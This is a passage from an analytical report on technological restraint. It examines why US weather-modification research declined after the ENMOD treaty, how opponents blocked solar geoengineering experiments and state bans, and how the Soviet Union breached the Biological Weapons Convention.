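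Historians date the decline differently. AIP puts the dramatic cut between 1972 and 1975, while Cotton and Pielke (2007) say in *The fall of the science of weather modification by cloud seeding* that funding began to fall appreciably by 1980. The table shows two cuts with a partial recovery between them. Spending in 1977 equalled its 1972 level in the dollars of the day, but after inflation it had regained only about a third of what it had lost.

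The Department of Commerce's *National Weather Modification Policies and Programs* (1979) also shows the first cut. It counts research on deliberate modification separately, and spending on that research fell from $136 million in 1972 to $72 million in 1975, in 2024 dollars. Cotton and Pielke put the budget after the second cut, in 1985, at $12 million instead of $10 million, but even the higher figure had only a quarter of the buying power of the 1972 budget.

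### The cut before the treaty

Most of the first cut came in fiscal year 1974, which began on 1 July 1973, ten days before the Senate asked for a treaty. Agencies had set their plans even earlier. GAO's *Need for a National Weather Modification Research Program* (1974) reproduces figures published in May 1973 that show the Interior Department planned to spend $3.25 million, about half of what it had spent the year before. Those figures were published a year before the Senate released the Popeye transcript and four years before governments signed the convention.

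The treaty therefore cannot explain this cut, but public anger might. Hersh's article and the Rapid City flood had both come in the summer of 1972. The Interior Department's Bureau of Reclamation, which builds dams and supplies water in the West, was paying for seeding research in all 17 western states, so it had reason to worry about local fears.

However, if anger about weather warfare in Vietnam had driven the cuts, they would probably have fallen on military research. Total spending dropped by $4.9 million between 1973 and 1974, but the Defense Department lost nothing. The Interior Department, which ran a programme for filling reservoirs, lost $2.5 million, and the National Science Foundation lost $1.5 million.

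Interior's budget began to recover within two years, and by 1979 it had regained about two-thirds of its loss, adjusted for inflation. We would not expect that recovery if civilian work had been hurt by a lasting, broader distrust of meddling with nature, of the kind Kwa describes. Changnon and Lambright report a simpler explanation, that general budget cuts coincided with growing disputes among scientists about whether seeding worked.

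### The cut after the treaty

The second cut, from $97 million in 1977 to $24 million in 1984, was slightly larger and came after the treaty was signed. Judging by timing alone, the treaty could have caused it.

A breakdown by agency makes this unlikely. In 2024 dollars, the Commerce Department, the Interior Department and the National Science Foundation each cut about $19 million over those seven years, and the Defense Department cut about $14 million. Even if the treaty caused the entire military cut, it would account for only a fifth of the fall. The rest was civilian work, which the treaty was not to hinder under its own terms. In the first two years after the signing, Interior and Commerce together increased their spending by about 9 percent after inflation.

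The civilian cuts have more direct explanations. The National Science Foundation had spent over $20 million in six years on a hail experiment in Colorado. Scientists quarrelled over it, and field operations largely ended in 1976. A study the foundation commissioned then advised the government either to spend at least $3 million a year on hail suppression for up to 20 years or to stop altogether. The foundation's weather-modification budget fell from $5.6 million in 1976 to $2 million in 1978.

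The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the Commerce Department's weather agency, ran a large rainmaking experiment in Florida. The second phase did not confirm the promising results of the first. The Reagan administration was also cutting NOAA's budget, and by 1982 the agency had virtually ended its own weather-modification research.

Weather modification's share of federal spending on atmospheric research fell from 6 percent in 1977 to about 2 percent in 1983, so general austerity does not fully explain the decline in its funding. Officials were choosing other subjects over it. In 1980 a National Academy of Sciences review left weather modification out of its three priorities for the coming decade, which were climate, atmospheric chemistry, and storms and other medium-sized weather systems.

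Congress also had no general wish to end rainmaking research, even though legislators had condemned weather warfare. Every year from fiscal 1982, NOAA dropped a joint research programme with the states from its budget, and Congress put it back.

Changnon and Lambright put much of the blame on poor management. The National Science Foundation lost its role as lead agency in 1968, and each department then pursued its own projects, often before the basic science was ready. Poor management may explain why the research achieved less than it could have, but not the timing of the cuts, because spending rose by about two-thirds in the four years after 1968.

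The hurricane programme is further evidence that the government still wanted results while it negotiated the treaty. Between 1974 and 1977 NOAA spent $28 million on new and improved research aircraft, mainly for Project STORMFURY. The project had not seeded a hurricane since 1971. That year American officials proposed moving it to the western Pacific, where there are more storms to test, but cancelled the plan after Japan and China expressed strong reservations. Foreign opposition was evidently enough to stop a peaceful experiment without a treaty.

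Civilian research therefore shrank greatly, but neither the dates of the cuts nor the agencies involved suggest that the treaty was the cause. Disappointing trials and competition from other research are more likely causes, although public opposition may have contributed to the first cut.

### The end of the Pentagon's research

The Defense Department spent $1.2 million on weather-control research in fiscal 1974 and $1.1 million in each of the next two years. Its spending rose to $2.8 million in 1977, when the United States signed the convention, and fell to almost nothing the following year. Changnon and Lambright, who report these figures, argue that the exposure of Popeye in 1974 caused a backlash that quickly reduced military research, but the figures do not show a quick reduction.

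The Department of Commerce gives lower figures for 1977 and a more gradual decline. It left out an air force project that spent about $4 million between 1975 and 1978 on a machine that used heat to clear warm fog, and this may explain part of the difference. If so, much of the military funding that ended had paid for something the treaty would have allowed.

Both sets of figures show no Defense Department spending on weather control by fiscal 1979, as we would expect if the treaty mattered. The Senate had still not approved ratification in November 1979, but a department can prepare for a treaty before it becomes binding, so the delay does not rule out an effect.

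The department also had its own reason to stop. According to the Commerce report, it concluded from Vietnam that weather modification "has little utility as a weapon of war". Officials embarrassed by the scandal might have said this anyway, but the conclusion is consistent with what the briefing officer had told senators about Popeye's results.

The air force kept one technique, clearing supercooled fog from its own bases, at a cost of about $60,000 a year. This was the method that worked most reliably, and the treaty also allowed it, so the decision doesn't show whether the air force was guided by results or by the law.

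American military research stopped, at least in the published budget, and this is the part of the record most consistent with the treaty. Much less is known about other countries. AIP reports that the Soviet government saw regional cooling with sulphate particles as a possible geopolitical weapon, and funded the climatologist Mikhail Budyko to lead a massive study of the possibilities. Budyko said publicly that any attempt to change the climate should have international approval.

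### The same treaty in other countries

The Soviet Union helped write the convention and joined it in 1978, but its largest weather programme carried on. Soviet crews used radar to find clouds where hail was starting to form and fired silver iodide into them with anti-aircraft guns. According to Time's *Meteorology*, the guns and radar covered 1.2 million acres (about half a million hectares) in 1964 and 1965. Burtsev's *Hail Suppression Activities in the Soviet Union* reports that in 1979, the treaty's first full year in force, 53 field units protected 6.5 million hectares, about 13 times the earlier area.

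These two figures do not show how much of the growth came after the signing, but a service of that size was not being wound down.

Soviet officials had a strong incentive to continue because they believed that hail suppression saved more money than it cost. In the 1965 trial, they reported crop losses of 3.1 percent in protected areas and 19 percent in unprotected areas nearby. They estimated that the benefits were about five times the cost, and the CIA judged this estimate probably accurate. However, the National Research Council concluded in 2003 that deliberate weather modification, including hail suppression, lacked convincing scientific proof. The Soviet state also controlled most of the country's farming, so it would keep most of the gain from any crops saved, whereas American rainmakers had trouble capturing the benefits of their work.

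China began seeding clouds decades before it joined the treaty in 2005, and continued afterwards. According to a research article cited by GAO, it spent $2 billion between 2014 and 2021, or about $250 million a year. That is more than the American research budget at its peak, even after adjusting for inflation, though the Chinese figure includes routine operations. Because the figure covers only spending from nine years after China joined, it doesn't show whether joining slowed or sped up the programme. China now uses seeding to reduce air pollution and fight wildfires as well as to produce rain. It also tries to make clouds rain before they reach places where rain would be unwelcome.

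In western Europe, being outside the treaty makes little visible difference. Operators use silver iodide to suppress hail both in France, which has never joined, and in Germany, which is a party. They burn it on the ground in France and release it from aircraft in Germany.

Some of the most ambitious recent programmes are in the Gulf, where water is scarce and governments can afford to experiment. Saudi Arabia reported spending over $256 million in 2022 on the first year of a regional seeding programme. The United Arab Emirates combines regular operations with a research fund that has awarded $22.5 million in grants since 2016. The country uses drones as well as aircraft, and has tried releasing electrically charged particles to help droplets merge. GAO did not check these governments' spending figures or whether the money had produced any rain.

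Counts of active countries don't show a reliable trend, because some rely on voluntary reports and others on researchers' searches. Seventeen countries reported projects to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) in 1978, although 74 had tried weather modification at some time. The WMO counted at least 50 active countries in 2015. GAO found 39 that were active between 2020 and 2024, but it searched only English-language sources and called its list a minimum. Still, the counts show that cloud seeding remained common throughout the treaty's life.

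Need and money seem to explain the differences between countries better than treaty membership does. Researchers told GAO that governments, like American customers, often suspend programmes once water is plentiful again. Belief in the method also matters, as the Soviet case shows, and Israel gave up routine seeding after its own trial found no clear effect. These comparisons are evidence against the broad claim that the treaty ended weather control, but not against the narrower claim that it discouraged weapons, because all these programmes have peaceful purposes that the treaty protects.

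### Cloud seeding in the United States today

Routine seeding also survived in the United States after federal research had nearly disappeared. In 1977 American cloud-seeding companies did about $5 million of business, half of it paid for by state governments. In 2024 dollars that is

$5 million × 5.18 ≈ $26 million.

According to GAO's *Weather Modification* (2026), state and local agencies in nine states spent or planned to spend at least $20 million on seeding in 2024. The two figures do not cover exactly the same work, but spending now appears to be on a similar scale. Federal research spending, by contrast, fell by about four-fifths between 1972 and 1985, after adjusting for inflation.

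The number of American seeding projects fell from 79 in 1977 to 37 in 1985. Changnon and Lambright suggest several reasons, including a lack of droughts, hard times for farmers and growing doubts about the field. The comparison exaggerates the long-term decline because demand was unusually high in 1977, a year of severe drought in the West.

Utah's state programme is the best funded. In 2023 the state approved $12 million in one-off funding and $5 million a year after that. Local water agencies and utilities in California spend between $5 million and $7 million a year on seeding. The Bureau of Reclamation, which once ran the largest federal research programme, has also resumed support on a small scale, with a $2.4 million grant in 2023 for seeding in the states that feed the Colorado River.

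New companies have also entered the business. Rainmaker, founded in California in 2023, seeds clouds from drones, a method that GAO listed in 2024 as under development or rarely used. Drones could reduce the cost of reaching a cloud, but it remains hard to show how much extra rain a customer has received.

Routine cloud seeding has not stopped in the United States. By July 2025, ten US states had reported weather-modification activity, while three had banned it. Any new limits in the country are coming from state legislatures, and the ENMOD Convention does not require them.

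### Why hostile use is hardest to judge

No government has admitted to weather warfare since Operation Popeye ended in 1972. The treaty may be the reason, but we would see much the same record if armies had no use for weather weapons or had deployed them secretly.

Hiding military cloud seeding would not be very difficult, because hostile flights can look like peaceful ones. In 1967, the year Operation Popeye began, the US Navy also seeded clouds in India to relieve a drought. In 1969 it did similar work with the air force in the Philippines.

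Even peaceful seeding in an open society is poorly recorded. The 1971 reporting law, which NOAA administers, carries fines of up to $10,000 for deliberately failing to report. When GAO checked a representative sample of 111 files from NOAA's public database, it estimated that 78 percent of initial reports contained at least one error. About a third had no map of where the seeding was planned. Four of the ten states GAO examined had publicly reported activities that did not appear in the database.

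These errors mostly reflect carelessness and do not suggest secret weapons. But if the US government cannot reliably say where its own citizens have seeded clouds, outsiders would have much more trouble finding a programme an army wanted to hide. Popeye became public only through leaks.

The long quiet since 1972 is also less surprising than it looks, because weather warfare was always rare. Popeye is the only well-documented campaign in the roughly 30 years between the first modern cloud seeding and the signing of the treaty. Suppose that such campaigns start at random, at an average rate of one every 30 years, and that the treaty has no effect. The chance of seeing none in the 49 years since the signing would be

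e^(−49/30) ≈ 0.20, or about one in five.

A rate based on a single case is very uncertain, but the calculation shows why decades without a known attack are only modest evidence that the treaty worked. Records of commanders asking to seed an enemy's clouds, and of lawyers refusing because of the convention, would be much stronger evidence.

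## Whether opposition can stop a technique expected to work

Cloud seeding was never reliable enough to show whether people will refuse a technique that works. Solar geoengineering is a better test because many experts expect reflecting sunlight to lower global temperatures at low direct cost. It is also closer than rainmaking to the climate control that von Neumann imagined in 1955. No government has tried it, and opponents have stopped even very small outdoor experiments.

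### How it would cool the planet

Most research has been on stratospheric aerosol injection. In the usual proposal, aircraft would release sulphur dioxide in the stratosphere, a layer of air above nearly all clouds and rain. The gas would turn into tiny droplets of sulphuric acid, which scatter some sunlight back into space. The droplets can last a year or more in the stratosphere, long enough for winds to spread them around the world, whereas rain washes them out within days or weeks near the ground.

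Large volcanic eruptions have the same effect. After Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines erupted in 1991, global temperatures fell by about 0.5°C for roughly two years, according to Hester and Segall's *The Case Against Blanket Bans* (2026). Lazard's *Planetary Power* (2026) explains that past eruptions and many different climate models suggest injections could start to lower the average temperature within months.

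A second method, marine cloud brightening, would spray fine sea salt into low clouds over the ocean. Water condenses on the salt, so the cloud has more, smaller droplets and reflects more light. The cooling would be more regional than with the first method.

Confidence in the method applies mainly to average temperature. Its other consequences are harder to predict, as von Neumann expected. Lazard reports that for some regions the models give conflicting predictions about whether rainfall would rise or fall. Reflecting sunlight also leaves the carbon dioxide in the air, so the oceans would keep getting more acidic. And if injections stopped suddenly after many years, the warming they had masked would return quickly, a danger known as termination shock. An expert can therefore be confident that the method would cool the planet and still doubt that it would leave every country better off.

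### Who would gain

Heninger's 2023 case study for AI Impacts puts the direct cost of stratospheric injection at $1–10 billion a year. He estimates the worldwide benefit at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century, which is most of the damage that climate change would otherwise do. Even with the lowest benefit and the highest direct cost, the benefit is

$1 trillion ÷ $10 billion = 100 times the cost.

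Heninger adds indirect costs of up to about $100 billion a year, because dimmer sunlight would reduce solar power and possibly crop growth. Including them, the same calculation gives

$1 trillion ÷ $110 billion ≈ 9 times the cost.

That is still a very good return, but all these figures are rough, and each range spans a factor of ten. Heninger judges the technique's risks to be much smaller than those of letting climate change continue, but nobody has measured them in a large outdoor test. Uncertainty about rainfall also makes it hard to say how much damage each country would avoid.

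The benefits would also be widely shared. Heninger thinks a large country acting alone might gain about $10 billion a year after costs, which is 1 percent of the lowest worldwide estimate. A coastal city could protect itself from floods with levees for the same money or less. He thinks an oil company that tried to save its market by making fossil fuels less harmful would gain only marginally and might face a backlash.

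His figure for large countries may be too low, since he bases it on what governments now spend on climate policy and expect to gain from it. A country that suffered a tenth of the world's climate damage could use solar geoengineering to avoid at least $100 billion of losses a year, many times the direct cost. The benefits of cloud seeding were also hard to capture, but a farmer often needed the neighbours to share the bill. A large country could pay for solar geoengineering alone and still come out ahead on paper, even though everyone else would benefit for free. The difficulty of capturing the benefit is therefore a better explanation of why companies have not tried to cool the planet than of why governments have not.

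### How opponents held it back

Heninger describes opposition at three stages: publishing papers, running outdoor experiments and using the technique. Before 2006 scientists treated the subject as taboo and published only one or two papers on it a year. That year Paul Crutzen, a Nobel Prize-winning atmospheric chemist, broke the taboo with an essay arguing that the idea deserved study. By 2009 researchers were publishing more than 50 papers a year.

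Opposition to experiments lasted longer. According to Heninger, most climate scientists oppose geoengineering, and government funders, who take their advice, rarely pay for research on it. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) reports that hundreds of researchers later signed the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, which called for an end to public funding.

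The nearest thing to an international ban is a decision that governments adopted in October 2010 under the Convention on Biological Diversity, a UN treaty to protect species and habitats. IO+'s *Serious concerns about Stardust's sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026) calls it a "de facto moratorium" and reports that countries may not use the technology on a large scale. But the decision only invites governments to consider guidance that no geoengineering that may affect biodiversity should take place until it has an adequate scientific basis and its risks have been properly assessed. The guidance exempts small studies in a controlled setting if they are needed to gather specific data and their effects have been assessed beforehand. The decision carries political weight but is not binding, and the United States has never joined the convention.

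Governments have not agreed on anything stronger. Lazard mentions two resolutions that failed to pass at the UN Environment Assembly. Switzerland led both proposals, in 2019 and 2024, and wanted the UN to gather and assess information about the technology. Their failure is therefore not evidence of restraint. Some opposing countries wanted fewer limits on geoengineering, and others feared that an official study would make it respectable.

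Opponents had more success against particular experiments. Harvard University's SCoPEx project planned to release a small amount of calcium carbonate dust from a balloon in the stratosphere and measure how it behaved. Its first flight, planned for Sweden in 2021, would have tested the equipment without releasing any dust. The Saami, an Indigenous people of northern Scandinavia, were among those who objected. Marcus reports in *Companies are coming up with plans to block out the sun* that they argued the plan violated their philosophy towards the Earth and did nothing about the root causes of climate change. The project's advisory committee recommended a pause, and the flight never took place. Harvard ended the project in March 2024.

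SCoPEx is good evidence that opposition can stop research. The scientists wanted to continue, and they had no disappointing results to discourage them because they had not yet collected any data in the stratosphere. The physical danger was tiny. The Saami objected to where the research might lead, and their objection would have applied equally to a harmless test.

The other well-known case ended within weeks. In 2024 researchers from the University of Washington began spraying sea salt from a decommissioned aircraft carrier in Alameda, California, to study marine cloud brightening, which they hoped to test later on a larger scale. The city stopped them, and its council then voted unanimously against letting the work resume. Consultants hired by the city found that the spray posed no health risk, according to KPCW's *Utah senator reintroduces bill to address chemtrail conspiracy theory* (2026).

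The Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Are Not a Good Reason to Ban Geoengineering Research* blames the vote on secrecy, because the researchers had not told residents or local leaders about the experiment well in advance. Events in Australia give this explanation some support. Researchers there have sprayed salt into the air above the Great Barrier Reef to see whether brighter clouds could protect the coral from heat. The technique was much the same, but people nearby could see what they might gain from it.

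The federation cites a tracker that lists 14 outdoor experiments planned between 2008 and 2028. Researchers have completed three, so there has been little outdoor research. The count does not show how many experiments opponents stopped, because some of the other 11 are still to come.

### From blocked experiments to no deployment

It is harder to show that opposition also prevented governments from using the technique, and Heninger's argument for this is indirect. He thinks large countries will not try to cool the planet before outdoor experiments have measured how well the method works and how risky it is. Opponents have blocked those experiments, so he concludes that they have also blocked deployment. If he is right, a fairly small number of campaigners and sceptical scientists have held back a technique worth trillions of dollars by stopping cheap early experiments, without a binding treaty.

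But a large country that badly wanted the technique could have run the experiments itself in a remote area, without a university committee's approval. No country is known to have done so, which suggests that governments were not very eager. They also had selfish reasons for caution, because changing the world's rainfall might damage their own harvests. Solar geoengineering therefore only partly meets AI Impacts' test for a resisted temptation, which requires holding back because of harms to others.

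Heninger finds two other common explanations insufficient. The first is that countries hold back because they fear a cheap way to cool the planet would weaken efforts to cut emissions. He replies that those efforts are already far from what a rational planner would choose. The second is that no institution exists to decide how much to cool the planet. He replies that large countries often pursue their own interests when international law is unclear.

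### Bans in American states

Since 2023, lawmakers in 38 American states have introduced 133 bills to ban solar geoengineering, weather modification or both, according to Hester and Segall. SRM360's *Proposals to ban solar geoengineering in the US* (2026) counts 37 states as of late July 2026, perhaps because it leaves out bills that concern only weather modification. Three states have enacted bans.

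Tennessee was the first state to prohibit intentionally releasing any substance or apparatus into the air for the express purpose of changing the temperature, the weather or the strength of sunlight. The Tennessee General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 2691* (2024) took effect in July 2024. Ezel's *TN Opinion No. 25-06* (2025) summarises a 2025 opinion by the state's attorney general that the law is enforceable on the ground, but that federal law may override it in the air, where most releases would happen.

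Florida followed in 2025 with much heavier penalties. Under the Florida Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 56* (2025), a violation is a felony with a fine of up to $100,000, and an aircraft operator can go to prison for up to five years. Airports must report every month on any aircraft equipped to release substances for these purposes. The act also repealed the state's weather modification licensing system and removed the environment department's duty to study the subject.

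Louisiana passed its ban the same year. The official digest of the Louisiana Legislature's *Act 95 (SB 46)* (2025) describes exceptions for firefighting, farming and forestry below 1,000 feet. Like Florida, Louisiana repealed its licensing rules for weather modification. The Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 189* (2026) added "the burning of fuel in an aircraft engine" to the prohibited methods. It became law without the governor's signature and took effect in August. Ordinary flights remain legal because the ban still covers only releases made for the express purpose of changing the temperature, weather, climate or sunlight.

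All three laws prohibit attempts to change the weather, so they cover cloud seeding as well as solar geoengineering. Hester and Segall, who oppose such bans, warn that some bills could make it a crime for a university researcher to run a climate model. The enacted laws apply only when something is released into the atmosphere, so they do not cover modeling.

False beliefs about aircraft trails helped these laws pass. The white lines behind aircraft are mostly water from the engines that has frozen in cold air, but about a tenth of Americans believe they are "chemtrails" containing toxic chemicals sprayed on purpose. The Tennessee bill's sponsors privately said they wanted to stop chemtrails, according to State Affairs' *Clear skies ahead?* (2024). Louisiana lawmakers used the word while debating their ban, as Axios' *Louisiana among at least 12 states seeking "chemtrail" ban* (2025) reports.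 In Utah, Senator Ron Winterton, who proposed making solar geoengineering a felony, said he had received perhaps 5,000 emails, texts and pictures about chemtrails.

The bans are weak evidence that a legislature can stop a valuable technology, because nobody in these states seems to have given one up. Tuquero (2025), in *Florida's attorney general said state is 'under attack' from weather modification*, reports that Florida had required a licence for weather modification since 1957 and that no one had ever applied for one. Hester and Segall report no documented violations of the new law. They also name five states with cloud-seeding programmes that have considered bans: Idaho, North Dakota, Texas, Utah and Wyoming. None of the five has enacted one. Legislators may find it easier to ban seeding where no farmer or water agency depends on it, though most states without seeding programmes have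 not passed bans either.

### Failed bills and a turn towards permits

The Federation of American Scientists counted 70 bans considered by 29 states in the 2026 sessions. Only one passed, presumably Louisiana's amendment. Arizona's senate had passed a ban in 2025, according to SRM360 (2025), but it did not become law. In Utah, one objection came from Senator Scott Sandall, who worried that officials would waste public money checking reports of ordinary aircraft trails.

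Congress has not passed a ban either. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, introduced the Clear Skies Act in July 2025, while people online were falsely blaming weather modification for deadly floods in Texas. Greg Steube, a Florida Republican, introduced a second bill, the Air Quality Act (H.R. 7452), on 9 February 2026. Bogardus (2026) reports in *Bill would empower EPA to root out climate tampering* that it would punish weather modification with up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $100,000 for each violation. According to BillTrack50 (2026), its definition covers cloud seeding and stratospheric injection. The bill attracted three Republican co-sponsors and went to three House committees, where it stalled. It will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

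A local government in Alaska has chosen to require permits instead. In the summer of 2026 Rainmaker, the drone-seeding company, ran tests near the town of Homer that surprised residents and officials. On 20 October the Kenai Peninsula Borough, which has just under 60,000 people, passed a law requiring anyone planning any weather modification or climate intervention to disclose the work and get a permit or face a fine (Segall, *Climate Permitting Works*, Federation of American Scientists, 2026). The borough also asked the state legislature to act, suggesting either a ban on unauthorised work or a permit system, but the state has adopted neither.

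Segall advocates this approach. He and Hester have drafted a model law for Texas that would require permits for large releases into the stratosphere and leave laboratory work, computer models and very small releases alone. It would also prohibit any activity that changes rainfall by more than 10 percent in a county, "as determined by" the state's environmental agency. That clause would be difficult to enforce because cloud-seeding researchers have struggled for decades to detect changes of that size, even in randomised trials.

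Permits would change what opponents can do, because a licensing agency can reject a dangerous release but also gives a careful researcher a lawful way to proceed. Neither SCoPEx nor the Alameda team had that option in practice. If many places copied the Kenai borough, outdoor research might become easier.

### Private money

Heninger wrote his case study in March 2023, the month Stardust Solutions was founded. The company, based near Tel Aviv and registered in Delaware, is developing reflective particles as an alternative to sulphur, along with equipment to disperse and monitor them, and wants governments as customers. By September 2026 it had raised $75 million, including a $60 million round led by the venture firm Lowercarbon Capital, according to Green Prophet's *Stardust's solar geoengineered $10 billion plan to blot out the sun* (2026).

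Private funding weakens one of the opponents' main tools, because scientists who advise public funders can keep a university team from getting a grant but have no such influence over a venture fund. State bans do little to stop a company that could launch from another state or country. The ENMOD Convention does not apply to cooling the planet for peaceful purposes, and the 2010 biodiversity decision is not binding.

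Stardust still depends on political approval. IO+ reported in March 2026 that Stardust planned outdoor experiments as early as April, but its chief executive, Yanai Yedvab, has said that it will not run field tests until specific rules exist, according to Infobae's *Geoingeniería solar* (2026). The company's $75 million is less than a tenth of the lowest estimate for one year of deployment. Investors can pay for the research that public funders refused, but only a government is likely to pay for the cooling, since a company cannot charge everyone who benefits.

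Make Sunsets, a small American company, released sulphur dioxide in Mexico without authorisation in 2022. It has since launched balloons in the United States and sold "cooling credits" to people who want to pay for the effect. The US Environmental Protection Agency has been investigating, but considers the amounts insignificant compared with a volcanic eruption. Opposition did not stop the launches, but they may end for lack of paying customers. In December 2026 the company had 13 months of cash left, according to Kloosterman's *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (2026).

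Those who doubt that restraint can last can reasonably argue that it is too early to call it a success. Scientists have discussed the idea openly for only 20 years, and opponents have had to block little more than a few balloon flights and sprayers. Resistance among researchers also seems to be weakening. In October 2026, more than 250 people from six continents met in Reykjavik for a three-day summit on deliberately intervening in the climate, which Heatmap News describes as a hesitant coming-out party for the field. Rivalry between states may also weaken restraint. In *Weather sovereignty*, Kelkar (2026) reports that some people in American policy debates now treat the ability to modify the climate as a matter of national security, and thinks some companies could deploy within a decade.

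The temptation to use the technique should also grow. Heninger's estimate of trillions of dollars a year is for the middle of the century, when climate damage will be greater than it is now. Governments have so far declined an untested technique whose largest benefits are decades away. Their restraint would be much more impressive if they still refused after experiments had shown the method to be fairly safe and a run of deadly heatwaves had led voters to demand it.

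## Whether bans hold when the weapon works

Solar geoengineering is still untried, so governments have given up little by refusing it. Weapons bans are a harder test, because armies had used some of the banned weapons or knew they would work. If states never give up an effective technology, these bans should have failed wherever the weapon was worth having.

### What makes a ban likely to last

In 1928 the scholar M. W. Royse argued that the more effective a weapon is, the less states tend to restrict it. He noted that the peace conference at The Hague had allowed high-explosive shells and torpedoes but condemned "perfectly useless" balloons. Crootof (2015), a legal scholar who quotes Royse, thinks later history partly supports him.

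Crootof compared attempts to ban nine kinds of weapon or warfare, from the crossbow to the blinding laser. She found that a ban is more likely to succeed if the weapon has little military use, if armies have another way to do the same job, and if the rule is clear and narrow. Earlier rules to build on, a public campaign, and support from the states that own the weapon also help. Campaigners nearly always argue that a weapon causes needless suffering or cannot spare civilians, but she thinks neither argument alone has much effect on whether a ban succeeds. Most failed bans covered weapons that were extremely effective and could do things no other weapon could at the time.

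Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, examine whether states want a ban and whether it is feasible. Whether states want it depends on how they weigh the weapon's military value against its horror. For a ban to be feasible, states need a clear rule, the ability to follow it in wartime, and some way to see whether others are following it. Agreement is also easier if only a few states have to take part. Scharre and Lamberth think armies in wartime keep to a ban mainly because they fear the enemy will retaliate in kind, and that it matters little whether the agreement is legally binding.

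They count the ENMOD Convention as a success, although they believe environmental weapons would "undoubtedly have military value". Operation Popeye's record gives little support to that belief, at least for rainmaking. The table applies the conditions to weather weapons as they stood in 1977.

| Condition | Weather weapons in 1977 | Effect on the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Military value | Popeye's effect was never verified | Helps |
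| Substitutes | Bombs could also block a road | Helps |
| Public feeling | Strong opposition in the United States | Helps |
| Ability to comply | No army depended on them | Helps |
| States needed | Two for the grandest schemes, but many could seed clouds | Mixed |
| Clear line | A threshold of harm, defined outside the treaty | Hurts |
| Verification | No inspections, and military seeding looks like civilian seeding | Hurts |

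The convention is weakest on clarity and verification, which matter most when a state wants to cheat. It has lasted anyway, probably because few states have wanted to cheat. Its survival is therefore poor evidence of whether a ban would hold on something armies badly want.

### The Soviet breach of the biological weapons ban

President Nixon ended American work on offensive biological weapons in November 1969. Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975. It forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons, so it is much stricter than the ENMOD Convention. But like ENMOD, it has no inspections, and a state that suspects a breach can only consult the other member states or complain to the UN Security Council.

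Experts disagree about how much the United States gave up. Crootof says it renounced biological weapons after concluding that they had limited military effectiveness. In *Nuclear blindness*, a history of the Soviet and Iraqi programmes, Davis (1999) maintains that the American weapons were usable. By 1969 the US military had accepted seven biological agents, and a plant in Arkansas could produce 650 tons of agent a month. Even if Davis is right, the United States still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

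The Soviet Union had nuclear weapons too, but it expanded its biological programme while it was signing the ban. It hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation for drugs and biotechnology. According to Davis, Biopreparat had 52 sites and at its height probably employed at least 50,000 people. Civilian work never made up much more than 15 percent of the activity at any site. The defence ministry's own laboratories employed about 15,000 more people. At least nine sites could each produce hundreds of tons of agent, and before 1985 the military had intercontinental missiles with plague warheads available.

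*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) traces the expansion to a decision made between 1969 and 1971. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money for genetic engineering, in which Soviet science was far behind. He supposedly said the Communist Party would not pay for ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas is not sure the quotation is genuine, but most of the former weapons scientists he and a colleague interviewed considered Ovchinnikov the programme's most influential advocate.

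Soviet officials also distrusted Nixon's announcement. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured American weapons laboratories that were being turned over to cancer research and complained that the visit was superficial. KGB officers told scientists in the secret laboratories that the Americans were still making biological weapons. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known this was false, but many soldiers and officials probably believed it. Regular inspections might have made the story harder to maintain.

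His account is much weaker on the Politburo's motives than on the laboratories. The Soviet documents are still secret, and most of his witnesses worked for Biopreparat without clearance to know about decisions at the top.

The treaty's procedures did not expose the programme. An accidental release of anthrax at Sverdlovsk in 1979 did not alarm Western governments, and a senior British official that year called the biological threat "nebulous". In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to the West. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he revealed an effort ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated. A joint American and British team first visited Biopreparat sites in January 1991, and a second senior official defected in 1992. President Boris Yeltsin publicly admitted the breach that year and ordered the programme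 to end. Russian officials under Vladimir Putin have since denied that the programme was ever offensive, and the military laboratories remain closed to outsiders.

Scharre and Lamberth nevertheless rate the convention "generally successful, with some exceptions". Most parties are not known to have cheated, so the rating is fair if every country counts equally. But one of the two superpowers ran the largest such programme in history while bound by the treaty, so the rating is too generous if the question is whether a ban can restrain a great power that wants the weapon.

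### Why talks on inspections failed

From 1995 the convention's parties tried to add a system for checking compliance. According to a summary by NTI, an American non-profit concerned with weapons of mass destruction, their draft as of April 2001 would have required governments to declare the facilities they could most easily turn to weapons work. Inspectors would have visited some of these sites at random and investigated accusations of cheating.

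The United States rejected the draft on 25 July 2001. USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) reproduces the reasons given by the American negotiator, Donald Mahley. He estimated that the United States alone had thousands, or even tens of thousands, of relevant facilities, and said the list kept changing. He argued that inspectors would see a small and nearly random selection, mostly in countries unlikely to cheat, and might learn the trade secrets of drug companies or the weak points of American defences against biological attack.

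Mahley also explained why inspections that suited chemical weapons would not work for biological ones. A limited number of plants make the main ingredients of chemical weapons, and they need recognisable equipment because the materials are toxic and corrosive. Inspectors can list those plants and return to them regularly. But almost any biological facility of reasonable size could be diverted to weapons work.

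Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that an American review had found 37 problems with the draft, and that no other country at the talks opposed it. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated biological weapons policy in the Clinton White House, wrote that the previous administration would have "embraced" the draft. In another dispute, Mahley complained that some delegations wanted to use the agreement to abolish export controls on sensitive biological technology. Brugger reports in *BWC Conference Suspended After Controversial End* that the United States proposed ending the talks altogether that December, and that the parties suspended their review conference in the uproar.

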